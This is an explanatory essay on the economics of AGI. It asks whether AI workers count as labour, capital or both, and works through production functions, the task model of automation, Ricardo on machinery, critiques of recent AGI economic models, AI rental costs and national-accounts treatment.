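# AGI as both worker and capital, and what this means for the theory of labour markets

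## Labour, capital and what earlier automation did to each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people can do. Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production, called factors of production, into land, labour and capital. Labour is the work that people supply. Capital is the equipment, buildings and other produced goods that people own and use to make something else. An AGI would resemble labour because it would do an accountant's or an engineer's job, but it would also resemble capital because a company would build it, copy it and write off its cost. The classification matters because much of what economists predict about wages, and about who receives the income from production, depends on labour and capital behaving differently.

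### How economists explain pay

Capital is a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the forty lorries a haulage firm has today. The work the lorries do is a flow, measured in tonnes moved per year. The stock has a purchase price, and its services have a rental price, which is the cost of using the stock for a period and consists of interest, wear and loss of value. A £10,000 machine that loses a tenth of its value each year costs £1,500 a year to use, before power and repairs, if its owner could earn 5 per cent on the money elsewhere. A wage is also the price of a flow, namely hours of work.

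The usual account of what sets wages starts from the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, explained it with a farmer deciding whether to hire another shepherd. The farmer needs no extra equipment for him and reckons he would save enough lambs to add twenty sheep a year to the farm's output. The farmer will hire the shepherd if he costs much less than the value of twenty sheep, but will hesitate if he costs about that much. Competition between farmers pulls the pay of an ordinary shepherd towards that value, and the same reasoning applies to the rental price of a machine.

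The marginal product of labour can be far below the average. Ten shepherds might produce a thousand sheep, an average of a hundred each, but if the last shepherd adds only twenty, the farmer will pay a wage worth twenty sheep. Much of the argument over machines and wages is about this gap, because a machine can raise output per worker without raising what one more worker adds.

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 identical machines, produces 100 units of output, and pays half of it to each side. Savers then pay for 300 more machines, while the number of workers stays where it was. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input by another when relative prices change: it is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers that goes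 with a one per cent change in their relative price. A common formula is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). With 400 machines and 100 workers it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Pay per worker | Pay per machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (at the start, with 100 machines) | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
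| 0.5 | 160 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 33% |
| Infinite | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |

The last column shows the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work. Two inputs with an elasticity below 1 are gross complements. Workers are then scarce relative to the new machines, so each worker becomes more valuable and the labour share rises. Above 1 the inputs are gross substitutes, and the labour share falls as machines multiply. The wage can still rise, and at an elasticity of 2 it rises by 50 per cent. Gross substitution means that workers receive a smaller share of a larger output, which need not make them poorer. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which a machine can replace a worker at a constant rate however many machines there already are. Output then rises by 150 per cent and the wage does not change.

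### Four differences between a worker and a machine

The example let machines quadruple while the number of workers stood still. That is one of four differences that usually separate labour from capital.

Labour can be rented but not bought outright, so it has a rental price but no purchase price. A firm can buy or rent a lorry, for example, but it can only hire the driver. In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx argued that a labour market can exist only if free workers sell their capacity to work for a definite period, because selling all of it at once would mean selling themselves into slavery.

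Labour also grows only with population. A country can find more hours through immigration or longer working days, but the world as a whole has to wait for children to grow up. Marshall wrote that parents choosing a trade for a child must look a generation ahead, so the supply of labour takes longer to respond to demand than the supply of most equipment. Free people also do not have children to meet demand for workers. If workers were supplied in the way that machines, horses or slaves are, Marshall argued, every input would earn roughly what it cost to produce and maintain, and there would be little left to explain about how income is divided. When machines earn high rents, firms build more of them until the rents fall, but high wages do not increase the number of people in the same way, or not for decades, so wages can stay well above the cost of keeping a worker alive.

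Third, workers, unlike looms, direct their own work. An employer who pays for a day's labour buys the worker's capacity to work, but the worker still decides how much effort and judgement to use. Before factories took over weaving, weavers at home also decided how many days to work, and they reportedly worked four days a week in their best years, around 1780 to 1800.

Pay for labour goes to the person who does the work, while the rental on a machine goes to its owner, who may own thousands of machines or none. Each person has only one working life to hire out, which limits how unequal ownership alone can make income from work. No such limit applies to income from machines.

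Skills already have features of both labour and capital. Economists call the skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings human capital. In an article for Econlib, the economist Gary Becker argued that schooling, training and medical care are capital because they yield income or other useful output over a long time. They also require investment. Becker estimated that the income students gave up by not working made up about three-quarters of the private cost of an American college education. Marshall had earlier seen little difference in motive between a father who builds up a business to leave to his son and one who pays for his son's medical training. But skills stay with the person who has them. *A Note on "Human Capital"* (2014), on the blog Organizations and Markets, argues that they are not strictly capital, since markets price a surgeon's services and never the skill itself,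 and no one can divide the surgeon's pay into a wage for effort and a rent on knowledge. This is right about prices, but Becker's point about investment still holds. People can build up human capital by spending on it, as they can machinery, but in the other three respects it remains labour.

### Automation in the task model

Adding machines never lowered the wage in the table above, and the same holds for any production function with two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output). The English cotton workers who rioted against spinning machinery in 1779 still had some reason for concern. A new machine may take over work that only people could do before, which changes the production function itself rather than just adding to the stock of machines.

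The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built their theory of automation around this distinction. In their task model, output comes from many tasks, and producers give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of this research, separates four kinds of technical change: making a type of worker better at the tasks they already do, making machines better at theirs, creating new tasks, and moving a task from people to machines. Only the last is automation in the strict sense.

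In a simplified version with ten tasks, each task takes a tenth of all spending, whoever performs it. At first, 100 workers do eight of the tasks and machines do two. Output is 100, so workers receive 80 in total. Engineers then mechanise two more tasks. Under the displacement effect, the same 100 workers crowd into six tasks, where an additional worker adds less than before, and labour's share drops from 80 to 60 per cent. The productivity effect works against this. Producers switched to machines because machines were cheaper, so output rises, which increases demand for the six tasks that people still do. If output rises to 120, workers receive 72, so their pay has fallen by a tenth even though output per worker has risen by a fifth. If output rises to 150, workers receive 90 and are better off than before, though their share is still 60 per cent. Workers break even if output rises by one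 third.

Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace are more likely to lower wages than machines that are much cheaper. Both displace the same number of workers, but the slightly cheaper machines make the economy hardly any richer.

The fourth kind of change can restore labour's share. If two of the mechanised tasks are replaced by new versions that need people, as a factory full of machinery needs mechanics, labour's share returns to 80 per cent. With output at 120, workers receive 96, so their pay has risen in proportion to output. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) found the same opposing effects in a much more general model. With the amount of capital held fixed in that model, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages, while new tasks do the reverse.

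### Why wages rose anyway

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). By about 1795 the best machines had cut that to 300 hours. Hand spinners lost their trade, but the productivity effect created work in weaving, because cheaper yarn increased the demand for weavers. Weaving was still a hand craft that people could learn quickly and practise at home. Thousands took it up, including many former spinners, and weavers' earnings rose to as much as 40 shillings a week.

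New tasks came later. Acemoglu and Johnson date them from the railway age of the 1830s and find them widespread only after about 1850, around when the gains from industry began to reach most workers. The growing stock of capital also helped workers, for the reason given in the table. Labour did not multiply as machines did, so it became relatively scarce and wages rose. Marshall, writing after a long rise in wages, said that the factors of production compete for employment but also create employment for each other, because their joint product is the only source of demand for any of them. As capital accumulates, the rate of interest falls and labour gets more of the joint product.

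All of this could happen while machines kept taking over work, but only if the people they displaced could move to tasks in which a person was still worth paying more than the year before. For about two centuries such tasks existed, at least on average and after a delay. Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, accept that wages eventually caught up with productivity, but note that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime.

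### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the early nineteenth century, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew that opinion two years later, in a chapter added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He now believed that substituting machinery for labour was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

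Ricardo's example is an employer with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. The employer takes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left to pay wages again. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000 he still has £20,000, but £14,500 of it is now in buildings, tools and the machine, and only £5,500 is left for next year's wages. Demand for labour has fallen by more than half, and the employer has no reason to mind, provided the machine keeps up his profit. Ricardo explained that he had earlier been wrong to assume that whatever raises owners' income must also raise the total product that workers live on.

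Ricardo admitted that his example was contrived in one respect, because the employer pays for the machine out of the wage bill, all in one year. He wrote that inventions actually come gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings, and that cheaper machine-made goods let owners save more, so demand for labour recovers in time. He also opposed discouraging machinery because he thought capital would move abroad and all the jobs it supported would be lost.

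A shorter example in the same chapter is harder to explain away. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food for fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses, so he replaces those fifty. Total output may rise while demand for labour falls, because food that would have gone to the men as wages now feeds the horses. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) restates Ricardo's conclusion in modern terms as capital-biased technological change, which can lower wages while raising GDP. The same thing happened in the ten-task economy, where output rose to 120 and pay fell to 72.

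The fate of the weavers probably prompted Ricardo's change of mind. Parliament was hearing their complaints just as he took his seat, and the power loom was starting to mechanise weaving as earlier machines had mechanised spinning. According to figures assembled by Acemoglu and Johnson, a handloom weaver in the cotton trade earned 240 old pence (one pound) a week in 1806, about twice a factory hand's wage. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence, less than the factory hand. Prices did not offset any of this fall, and weavers' real wages more than halved in those fourteen years. The number of weavers still rose from 184,000 to 240,000, because the cotton factories hired too few people and no other industry was booming. Across the British economy, real wages were roughly flat until some time in the 1830s.

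The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since 1800, yet Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against a quarter of a million handloom weavers. Anyone could enter the trade, and tens of thousands did, which would probably have lowered pay somewhat even without the machine. The loom capped the price of woven cloth and kept wages from returning to their old level. Acemoglu and Johnson add a political cause. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain together, so they had little means of claiming a share of the gains even where productivity rose. That explanation falls outside the simple theory in which competition sets pay at the marginal product. There is little doubt that machinery hurt the weavers, but Krugman notes that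 economists still argue over whether it hurt British workers as a whole in this period, partly because the data are thin.

Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that if machines could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor". He did not expect this to happen, because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", as he put it in his chapter, and it takes men to build it. Decades later, Marshall relied on the same fact to argue that capital could never replace labour in general. Replacing labour with machinery, he reasoned, meant replacing some workers with others, who made the machines, and waiting longer for the return.

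*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute (the capacity of chips to perform calculations) into every kind of valuable work, with no human input or guidance. Under this definition, some finite amount of compute could do any given job, including physical jobs done through machines the system controls, but the amount might be so large that hiring a person remains cheaper. An AI worker, meaning a running AI system that does a job a person could hold, would direct itself as labour does. But its owner could buy it outright, keep what it earns, and add more by investing, without waiting for anyone to be born.

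## The view that AGI is both a worker and capital

Some economists think an AGI would be both labour and capital, or would need a new category. The boldest claim is in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, where Stiefenhofer (2025), an economist at Newcastle University, writes that AGI "is both a worker and an owner" and dissolves the boundary between labour and capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026) are more precise in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They call AI workers "artificial labour" and describe it as labour-like in production, because it does tasks that would otherwise need people, but capital-like in accumulation, because firms can own it and add to it by investing.

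This view is attractive because classifying AGI as only capital or only labour is misleading. An economist who treats it as capital is right about who owns it and how its numbers grow, but may assume that it sits idle until someone uses it, like a tool. Treating it as labour correctly describes the work it does, but wrongly suggests that its supply depends on births and that it keeps its pay.

### Assumptions hidden in the two words

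Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists often make the mistake of reasoning about AGI as if it were an injection-moulding machine, because they have learned to call it capital. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the words "labour" and "capital" tie a superficial difference, whether something is flesh and blood, to unspoken assumptions that would not hold for AGI. By AGI he means chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by themselves what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. This definition puts more weight on initiative than one based on economically valuable work. He acknowledged in August 2025 that no such system existed yet.

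In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), Byrnes applies two economic rules to AI workers. The first is that when a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. Economists call the opposite belief, that there is only so much work to go round, the lump of labour fallacy. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise for a while, but producers learn from experience to make it more cheaply. AI workers would be both labour and a manufactured product. If the first rule holds for them, there will be valuable work for them however many there are. If the second also holds, each one will cost less than the last. Byrnes concludes that this market has no equilibrium price and that the number of AI workers would grow explosively. He cites as a precedent humanity's growth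 from a few thousand people to eight billion.

The claim about equilibrium goes too far. A market can clear every day while the quantity sold grows every year, as happens in some economists' models of growth. Both rules are also generalisations from experience, and either could fail if chips or electricity became scarce. Wages held up as populations grew partly because the stock of machines grew too. But Byrnes is right that people who reason only from labour markets will miss the falling cost of AI workers, while those who look only at product markets will probably underestimate how much work there is for AI to do.

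Someone can accept that AI is a mixture without expecting explosive growth. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) rejects the idea that AI amounts to an increase in labour supply, in capital or in total factor productivity (the part of output that measured inputs do not explain), "though it is some of each of those". He compares it to Star Trek technology landing in the backyard, whose effect depends on how long people take to fit it in with everything else they do. He thinks the standard growth models will not give reliable answers. In February 2025, he guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth. Byrnes and Cowen agree that the old categories fit badly, but they expect very different economies because they disagree about how much AI will be able to do without people and how quickly firms and governments can absorb it.

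### Digital labour as a separate factor

Another response is to add a factor of production. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) asks whether economists should count "digital labour", the ability of AI systems to do cognitive work autonomously, alongside capital and human labour. The paper starts with a measurement problem. If an AI assistant lets a team handle 30 per cent more customer inquiries, the firm may attribute the gain to "efficiency". Similarly, national statistics assign whatever the measured inputs cannot explain to total factor productivity. Accounting rules also keep most AI systems that firms develop for their own use off the balance sheet, so a system that will be used for years can appear as an ordinary expense.

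They claim that digital labour differs from both older factors in these ways:

| Property | Capital | People's labour | Digital labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Machines, but also software | People | Models, code and data |
| Cost of one more | High | Nobody can copy a person | Close to zero |
| Use by many at once | Not machines, but software yes | No | Yes, though owners can restrict access |
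| Change with use | Wears out | Learns, slowly and at high cost | Can improve from data and feedback |
| Loss of value | Predictable wear | Ageing, illness, fading skills | Sudden, when data go stale or a better method appears |
| Tasks | Replaces manual and repetitive work | Cognitive, emotional and physical work | Replaces people in some tasks and helps them in others |
| Place in the accounts | An asset that loses value | Wages and benefits | Often missing |

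The entry on copying needs correcting because it describes the trained model, not the work the model does. Any number of firms can use the same model without wearing it out, but each running copy uses chips and electricity, and two firms cannot use the same hour on the same chip. A firm that wants twice as much work from the same model needs roughly twice the compute. Digital labour, meaning the work done, is therefore scarce in the same way as machine time.

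Several other entries distinguish AI from lathes better than from software, which economists already count as capital. Software also has no physical form and can go out of date overnight. Farach and his co-authors also write that the "compensation" of digital labour is the return on its owner's investment, which is how capital earns its income. The case for a new factor of production rests mainly on the ability to do a whole job, which software has mostly lacked.

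Farach and colleagues compare digital labour to human capital. Economists at first resisted treating education as a form of capital, then accepted it, and by 1992 a growth model that included human capital alongside machines and labour explained differences between countries much better. It is fair to test any new factor by whether it improves a model in this way, and digital labour has not yet passed that test. Researchers could roughly measure human capital by years of schooling. For digital labour, Farach and colleagues suggest that firms track measures such as queries resolved, accuracy and time saved. These may help a manager, but they cannot be added up to give the quantity of digital labour in a whole economy.

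All three work for Microsoft, where Spataro is chief marketing officer for AI at Work, according to UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication. A survey question in Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* describes AI agents as "digital team members". A company that sells such agents has an interest in customers thinking of them as staff, so the proposal deserves some extra scrutiny, though the points about measurement can be judged on their merits.

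A separate symbol for AI is most useful when AI does something in the model that ordinary machines and workers do not. In a later paper, *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) keeps AI separate from both machines and labour but now calls it "agent capital". It reduces c, the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up, according to c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK_A), where c₀ is the initial share, K_A is the amount of agent capital, γ is its effectiveness, and f is the share always needed for decisions that only a person can make. If each subordinate takes a tenth of the manager's time at first, the manager can supervise ten. If f is 2 per cent, no amount of AI will raise that above fifty. In a newsroom, AI could draft the routine briefs, but an editor would still decide whether to run a contested story. Farach assumes this floor and does not measure it. AI does part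 of a manager's job in this model even though it is called capital, which shows that a separate factor can be useful without settling whether AI is really labour.

### What would be new compared with earlier machines

Those who hold the mixed view make four main claims about how AGI would differ from earlier automation.

One difference between AGI and earlier machines is its generality. A power loom could only weave, so a displaced weaver could look for work in a trade that had not been mechanized. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) defines AGI partly by its ability to transfer knowledge between domains. A worker who lost a job to such a system would have to compete with it in the next occupation too. Electricity and computers were also general technologies, but engineers had to build a particular machine or write a particular program for each use.

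In Stiefenhofer's account, an AGI would also make decisions and carry out tasks without human oversight. Ricardo was confident that people would keep some work because machinery needed men to operate it. Farach's editor is an example of work that might still need human oversight, either because the decision needs judgement that AI lacks or because somebody has to be accountable for it.

Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a developer that has trained a model once can run as many copies as it has chips for. Stiefenhofer calls AGI labour infinitely scalable at near-zero marginal cost. This overlooks the compute that every copy needs, although the training cost does not rise with the number of copies, as it does with the number of surgeons.

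The most important claim for the task model is that AGI could take on new tasks as soon as they appear, so new tasks would no longer restore labour's share of income. Most people today work in job categories that did not exist in 1940, according to research that Farach cites. People got that work because nobody had yet built a machine for it. In the ten-task economy, two new tasks raised workers' pay from 72 to 96. If AI can do the new tasks from the first day and costs less than people, workers' pay stays at 72.

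All four properties more or less follow from the definition of AGI, so listing them is not evidence that such a system will exist or be cheap. But they show why the history of the power loom is a poor guide to what would happen if AGI did exist.

### Stiefenhofer's equations

Stiefenhofer tries to turn the mixed view into mathematics. He divides AGI into two inputs. AGI labour is an autonomous economic agent that fills roles traditionally held by people, in digital or robotic form, without fatigue or other biological limits and without a wage. AGI capital is an autonomous asset that raises productivity, improves investment decisions and manages resources by itself. His basic production function is

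Q = A · L^a · L_AGI^b · K^c · K_AGI^d

where Q is output, A is the general level of productivity, L is people's labour, L_AGI is AGI labour, K is "human-owned" capital and K_AGI is "AGI-owned" capital. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. Every input earns its marginal product, so AGI labour has a wage in the equations, although by definition it receives none.

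Stiefenhofer then defines an index of power, S, as the share of all income that goes to the two AGI inputs:

S = (w_AGI · L_AGI + r_AGI · K_AGI) / Y

Here w_AGI is the pay for a unit of AGI labour, r_AGI is the return on a unit of AGI capital, and Y is total income. He takes a rise in S to mean that economic power is moving from people in general to whoever owns the AGI, which he calls techno-feudalism.

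With fixed exponents, however, S cannot rise. Suppose the exponents are 0.4 for people's labour and 0.2 for each of the other three inputs, and that A and all four inputs equal 1. Output is then 1, people's wage is 0.40 and S is 40 per cent. Doubling AGI labour raises output to about 1.15 and people's wage to about 0.46. Pay per unit of AGI labour falls from 0.20 to 0.11, so total pay to AGI labour grows only in proportion to output, and S stays at 40 per cent. With a hundred times the original amount of AGI labour, people's wage would be 1.00 and S would still be 40 per cent. In any Cobb–Douglas function an input's share of income depends only on the exponents, so S always equals (b + d)/(a + b + c + d). Stiefenhofer derives this expression for a variant of the model with knowledge spillovers, yet he describes the basic function as showing a gradual shift of power to AGI.

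S changes only if the exponents change. If a falls and b rises, producers have moved tasks from people to AI workers, which is automation in the strict sense and can lower wages. Stiefenhofer would have to add this shift as an assumption about technology, because it does not follow from calling AGI both labour and capital.

The function also makes people indispensable, because output is zero when L is zero. Stiefenhofer's summary nevertheless lists Cobb–Douglas as a case in which AGI can replace people if AGI's exponents are larger than theirs. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, reasons that the wage falls to zero as firms dismiss their workers. His wage equation implies the reverse, because the few remaining workers become more valuable. In the example with exponents of 0.4 and 0.2, cutting the number of workers by 90% would raise the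 wage from 0.40 to 1.59. Later in the same paper, he draws a curve on which human economic power collapses as AGI spreads. The curve comes from a formula in which wages decline exponentially with AGI labour, so he assumed the collapse from the start.

A more flexible function does not rescue the argument about wages. In *The Future of Work and Capital*, Stiefenhofer uses one with a single elasticity of substitution for all four inputs. With the same weights as before, it is

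Q = (0.4L^ρ + 0.2L_AGI^ρ + 0.2K^ρ + 0.2K_AGI^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is again 1/(1 − ρ). The results below come from multiplying AGI labour and AGI capital by a hundred, with the other inputs left at 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | People's wage | Share going to people's labour | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (at the start) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.10 | 66% | under 1% |
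| 1 | 6.31 | 2.52 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 21.16 | 1.84 | 9% | 87% |
| Infinite | 40.60 | 0.40 | 1% | 99% |

The wage never falls as AGI increases, because in this function it equals 0.4 × (Q/L)^(1−ρ), and more AGI raises Q while L stays the same. In Stiefenhofer's formula for the case where AGI capital grows without limit, the wage depends on AGI capital raised to the power 1 − ρ, so it also grows without limit for any ρ between 0 and 1. This contradicts his statement that the wage goes to zero.

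The last column gives Stiefenhofer more support. When the elasticity is above 1, most of the income eventually goes to the AGI inputs. With an elasticity of 2, their share rises from 40 to 87 per cent, while the wage more than quadruples. If power depends on shares of income, Stiefenhofer's worry about power could be justified even though his prediction about wages is wrong.

### One input instead of two

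There is a further problem with having two AGI inputs. *The Future of Work and Capital* describes AGI capital as consisting of AI hardware and algorithms, which are what AI workers run on. Suppose each AI worker needs a fixed amount of this equipment, say k units. Then K_AGI = k · L_AGI, and the Cobb–Douglas function becomes

Q = (A · k^d) · L^a · K^c · L_AGI^(b+d)

with a single AGI input whose exponent is the sum of the earlier two. Counting both is like entering a haulage firm's lorries in the equation and then entering the haulage they do as another input. The chips and the trained model are a stock, and the work of the AI workers is the flow of services from it. Two inputs would make sense if AGI capital did something besides running AI workers, or if firms could vary the amount of equipment per AI worker, but Stiefenhofer's definitions do not keep the two apart in this way.

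The word "owner" is also a problem. Stiefenhofer calls AGI an owner but then says that power concentrates in those who control its infrastructure, who are people and companies. If these people and companies own the AGI, they also receive the income that S measures, and the AGI owns nothing. Whether the law could let an AI system own property is a separate question.

The view is that AGI would do a person's job, and that somebody else would own it and keep what it earned. Both claims are plausible, and one can hold them without any production function, but neither is enough to predict whether wages would rise or fall.

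Edhan and Hellman build a model with a single AI input that fits this reduced version better. People and AI workers contribute to a common pool of labour services, M:

M = [(1 − β) · a^θ · L^ρ + β · Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Λ is the capacity of the AI workers, and β is the share of tasks they do. The term a^θ represents how much AI helps people in their remaining tasks, and ρ, between 0 and 1, represents how easily AI workers and people replace each other within the pool. Buildings and machines then combine with M as a whole. People and AI workers compete inside the pool and share the same equipment, so adding AI workers can lower people's total income from work if the two are close enough substitutes, and raises it if they are not. Even on a path towards full automation, pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks, because the number of these jobs keeps falling.

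AGI's role as capital affects who pays for automation. Workers' savings now fund part of new investment, so automation may run short of funds if it cuts workers' income too quickly. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI workers are enough to maintain and expand the whole system.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and save a tenth of it, while the owners of machines and AI workers receive 40 and save two-fifths. Upkeep and further automation cost 20. The owners save only 16, so the other 4 has to come from the workers' savings of 6. After another round of automation, output falls to 98, but owners now receive 55 and save 22. If upkeep and further automation now cost 21, the owners can pay for all of it themselves. Automation has become self-financing even though it reduced output, a possibility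 that Edhan and Hellman derive. They assume that the saving rate on each kind of income stays fixed. If the owners' saving rate fell to a third after this round of automation, they would save only about 18 and would still need the workers' savings.

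## The view that AGI is only capital

Many economists would say that Edhan and Hellman's "artificial labour" is simply capital, because firms buy it with savings, own it and keep what it earns, and equipment counts as capital however intelligent it is. Marxists also count such a system as capital, but because in Marx's theory only people's work adds new value to goods. A machine adds none, even if it does a worker's whole job.

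### What an AI worker costs to hire

On the mainstream view, anything that people produce, own and hire out is capital. This definition ignores what the thing can do, so slaveholders could apply it to people. Economists have already widened the category from buildings and machines to include software, research and, most recently, data. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) put AI into a production function "on the same footing as equipment or structures". They trace the practice of modelling automation as capital to a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira.

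The main advantage of this classification is that it lets economists work out what an AI worker's services should cost. Suppose an investor buys a machine for a price P and hires it out for a year at a rent R. Running costs are m, and over the year the machine loses a fraction d of its value. At the end of the year the investor has R − m from the hire and a machine worth (1 − d)P. Lending the money at an interest rate i would have left the investor with (1 + i)P instead. If the machine did better than the loan, other investors would buy machines too, and rents would fall as the supply grew. If it did worse, nobody would replace the machines that wore out, and rents would rise. Competition therefore pulls the two amounts together:

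R − m + (1 − d)P = (1 + i)P

which gives the rental price:

R = (i + d)P + m

Suppose a machine that runs an AI worker costs $30,000 and the annual interest rate is 8 per cent. Over a year, the machine loses 30 per cent of its value, and power and repairs cost $3,600. In that time it does work that would take people 4,000 hours, about as much as two full-time employees do.

| Cost | Per year | Per hour of human work |
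|---|---|---|
| Interest | $2,400 | $0.60 |
| Loss of value | $9,000 | $2.25 |
| Running costs | $3,600 | $0.90 |
| Rental price | $15,000 | $3.75 |

Such a machine would lose value mainly because better machines arrive, rather than because it wears out. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that AI chips of a given quality became about 27 per cent cheaper each year between 2013 and 2024. If an equally good new machine became 27 per cent cheaper, a machine that wore out by 4 per cent a year would lose 30 per cent of its value in a year. If the price of new machines were stable, the same AI worker would cost $1.80 an hour. Rapid progress therefore makes an AI worker more expensive to own this year, although a buyer who waits a year pays $21,900 for the machine, which brings the cost to $2.98 an hour.

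*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) has a similar formula for AI, which it treats as a bundle of software, data and compute. The formula subtracts the yearly fall in the price of new AI capital from the rental, but by the paper's own definitions it should be added, because the fall is a loss to the owner.

The hourly figure also depends on how many hours the machine is used. If it had only 2,000 hours of work, interest and loss of value would still come to $11,400, and an hour would cost $6.60 even if running costs halved. An employer who needs a person for half the year can usually hire one for that time and not pay for the rest.

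### Who is paid when an AI worker works

For the customer, the $3.75 resembles an hourly wage. It is the price of an hour of the AI worker's time, and under competition it equals the AI worker's marginal product. It also caps what a person can charge for the same work. But the AI worker receives none of it. The running costs go to the power company and the repairers, the depreciation charge pays for the next machine, and the interest goes to whoever put up the money.

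The pay of an AI worker also responds to demand differently from a person's. Suppose AI accountants are scarce at first and their work sells for $20 an hour. The owner of one machine takes in $80,000 a year against costs of $15,000, which attracts other investors. As they add machines, the marginal product of an AI accountant falls until an hour sells for about $3.75, which just covers the machine's costs. Marshall made this point about inputs supplied like machines. It does not hold for human accountants, who could stay scarce and well paid for years.

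Several owners would usually share the rental. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe an industry in which cloud companies own most of the data centres and charge customers by the hour for each chip they use. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these companies and sell their models' output to other firms, usually priced per million tokens. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The token price has to cover the rent on the chips and whatever the developer earns on the trained model. It can also include monopoly profit, which the formula leaves out. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the chip and server industry as oligopolies with high margins.

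Token prices are the nearest thing to a published wage for AI workers. Averaging the prices for input and output, Bontadini and colleagues find that a million tokens from a leading model cost $45 in March 2023 and $21 in March 2026. The cost of a task that uses 200,000 tokens would have fallen from $9 to $4.20, and the later model would probably have done it better. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that the price fell by 38.5 per cent a year, with a margin of error from 14 to 56 per cent. The estimate is based on nineteen model releases. The adjustment divides each price by a benchmark score whose scale is arbitrary, so the result is better evidence that the price is falling than of how fast it is falling.

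### AI in the national accounts

Government statisticians also classify AI as capital, though much of what firms spend on it never appears as investment. The *System of National Accounts 2025*, which the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025, is the international standard for measuring GDP. The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for that standard and for the IMF's own manual on international payments, classifies AI as a "special type of software". AI stays in that class even when a system also includes data and hardware, because software controls the whole system. A robot or tractor with AI built in still counts as equipment. Under these rules, a system that did an accountant's entire job would be in the same asset class as a spreadsheet program.

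The draft encourages countries to report AI separately within software. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, warn that AI investment and its associated inputs and outputs will remain hard to value. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the American accounts do not yet have a line for AI.

Whether a firm's spending on AI counts as investment depends on how the firm obtains it. A fixed asset is something that a firm has produced or bought, expects to use in production for more than a year, and bears the risks and rewards of owning. A model that a bank builds for its own use qualifies, and so does a copy licensed for several years. If the bank pays regularly for access without a long-term contract, statisticians record the payments as purchases of a service (Inter-secretariat Working Group on National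 Accounts, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*). Tokens bought as needed are an intermediate input, like electricity, because the bank uses them up in producing something else.

The distinction prevents double counting. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, with $25 from the AI provider and $75 from the software company. Adding the $25 to the $100 would count the code generator twice. If the company had instead bought a $100 program to use for years, the whole $100 would have been investment.

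In this example, employees of the two companies receive $75 of the $100, including the $20 that the AI provider pays its own staff. They would have received $80 if the software company had spent the $25 on hiring a programmer instead of renting an AI worker. If the AI provider had also automated its own work and employed nobody, they would have received $55.

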